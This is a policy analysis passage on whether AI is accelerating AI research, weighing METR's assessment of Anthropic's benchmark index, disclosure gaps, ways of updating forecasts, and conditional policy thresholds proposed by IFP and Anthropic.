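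The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines benchmark scores. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that alternative analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change.

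METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years of progress. It rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. AI mostly helped by assisting people, and could not yet make the most important contributions by itself. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

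Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for future access. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

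The index includes three models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude there had been one jump and no lasting change in pace. This situation is close to the secret acceleration that worried the CSET participants.

Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has improved over time. If other companies did the same, as OpenAI has urged, outsiders could compare the companies' progress in the main stage of training.

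| Evidence | Who measured it | Bearing on CSET's takeaways |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | METR | Their limits support the takeaway that existing measures are insufficient. They don't show whether research is accelerating. |
| Unpublished research questions | Kirgis and colleagues | Supports the same takeaway, since agents that were good at engineering still failed at research. |
| Merged code and research "led" by Claude | Anthropic | Strongly supports the takeaway that companies use AI more as it improves. Leaves open whether progress will accelerate or level off. |
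| Research intern | OpenAI | The same, with continued human intervention as a reason for caution. |
| Fixed-task pilot | METR | Supports the takeaway that better models are more useful for research. Too narrow to say anything about the pace of the field. |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index | METR, with Anthropic's data | Supports the warning about strategic surprise and weakens the case for an early plateau. The redactions support the takeaway about patchy, voluntary disclosure. |

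### New data and old disagreements

Toner and colleagues predicted that new data might not settle the dispute between people who expect rapid acceleration and those who expect a plateau. METR's assessment is the best test of that prediction so far. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo responded that the intelligence explosion seems to be coming "in 2027 after all". A year earlier, his median date for AI that can do virtually everything people can was 2030. The article also quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who thought the assessment was "missing too much".

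The assessment changed some minds. Ryan Greenblatt, who signed the CSET report, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Most of the people known to have changed their forecasts already took an intelligence explosion seriously, but Mother Jones reports that some former sceptics have partly changed their views.

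CSET's prediction has therefore held up fairly well, but partly because of missing evidence, which has little to do with rival assumptions. The sceptic complained about that missing evidence, and Anthropic could fix the problem by publishing more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she too wants much more concrete evidence.

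Even with full disclosure, people could still disagree about where the pace of research is heading. Under Amdahl's law, AI could double the pace by doing half of the work instantly. Someone who expects people to remain essential can therefore accept METR's figure and predict that the pace will soon stop rising, while someone who expects an explosion can accept it and predict another rise.

A single doubling can't show which view is right, because the answer depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. In a July 2026 METR note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of whether this feedback could become self-sustaining. Such a model can show how strong the feedback would have to be. Further measurements in 2027 could then show whether the pace is rising as the model requires.

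### Deciding in advance what would change a forecast

Before a workshop ends, organisers should ask each participant to record separate probabilities for full automation and for faster progress, and to say which observations would change those probabilities and by how much. This makes it harder for participants to explain away surprises later.

Suppose a participant gives a 30% chance that AI progress will keep accelerating and a 70% chance that bottlenecks will hold it back. The test is whether, by the end of October 2027, an outside group finds Anthropic's index rising at least three times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The participant thinks this finding is 60% likely if progress keeps accelerating and 15% likely if bottlenecks hold it back. If the group reports this finding, the odds of continued acceleration should quadruple, raising the forecast from 30% to 63%.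 If no outside group does so by the deadline, the odds should be multiplied by 0.40/0.85, lowering the forecast to 17%.

The measurement has to be as clear as the threshold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* gives, in its title, a result that would change a forecast. But the post also raises the questions of what Anthropic asked its staff and how long they spent answering. Without those details, a survey that reports a fourfold gain does not establish that the gain is real.

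Participants also need to decide what to do if a company stops publishing the figure. A company might become more secretive because its research is speeding up, so silence may be weak evidence of acceleration. If one unusually good model raises the index, the staff's estimates of their own productivity and the amount of merged code, participants should count it as one surprise rather than several.

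The organisers should then poll the same people again on a fixed date, because if they wait for striking news, they will mostly ask when people are alarmed. CSET could poll its participants every July, score any forecasts that have come due, and hold another meeting if the answers have changed in ways that written reasons don't explain.

### How policy authors use the evidence

The Institute for Progress (IFP) tried to base policy on this sort of evidence in its August 2026 report. The report responded to an open letter in which employees of AI companies claimed that full automation was close, that it would pose serious risks, and that governments should prepare to "pace" it. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but only limited evidence that partial automation was already speeding up AI progress. It also accepted that even full automation might only sustain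 the existing trend.

IFP is less careful when it writes that METR estimates AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The figure comes from a note in which Thomas Kwa describes a deliberately simple model with eight parameters, and METR says its notes don't necessarily reflect the organisation's views. The forecast is also about automation, so it doesn't show how much faster AI would improve.

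Because the evidence was uncertain, IFP proposed conditional rules, under which the government would encourage any company that crossed a risk threshold to move staff and computing power into practical applications or into research on safety and resilience. AI progress could still be much faster than today. IFP suggests this could appeal to both sides of the dispute, since people who doubt that companies will reach the thresholds would expect the rules to impose little burden.

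METR's later assessment makes acceleration look more likely than IFP could show in August, but conditional rules don't need rewriting each time the evidence changes. People do need to be able to agree on when a threshold has been crossed, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this is difficult. The company's policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, and counts it as crossed only if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic plans to strengthen its security and internal monitoring by the time the threshold is reached.

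In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed their early-warning threshold by mid-July. The best estimate of 1.9 is just under 2, and its confidence interval extends well to either side. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. A government that adopted IFP's plan would have to choose the baseline, the measure and the judge before any company came this close to a threshold.
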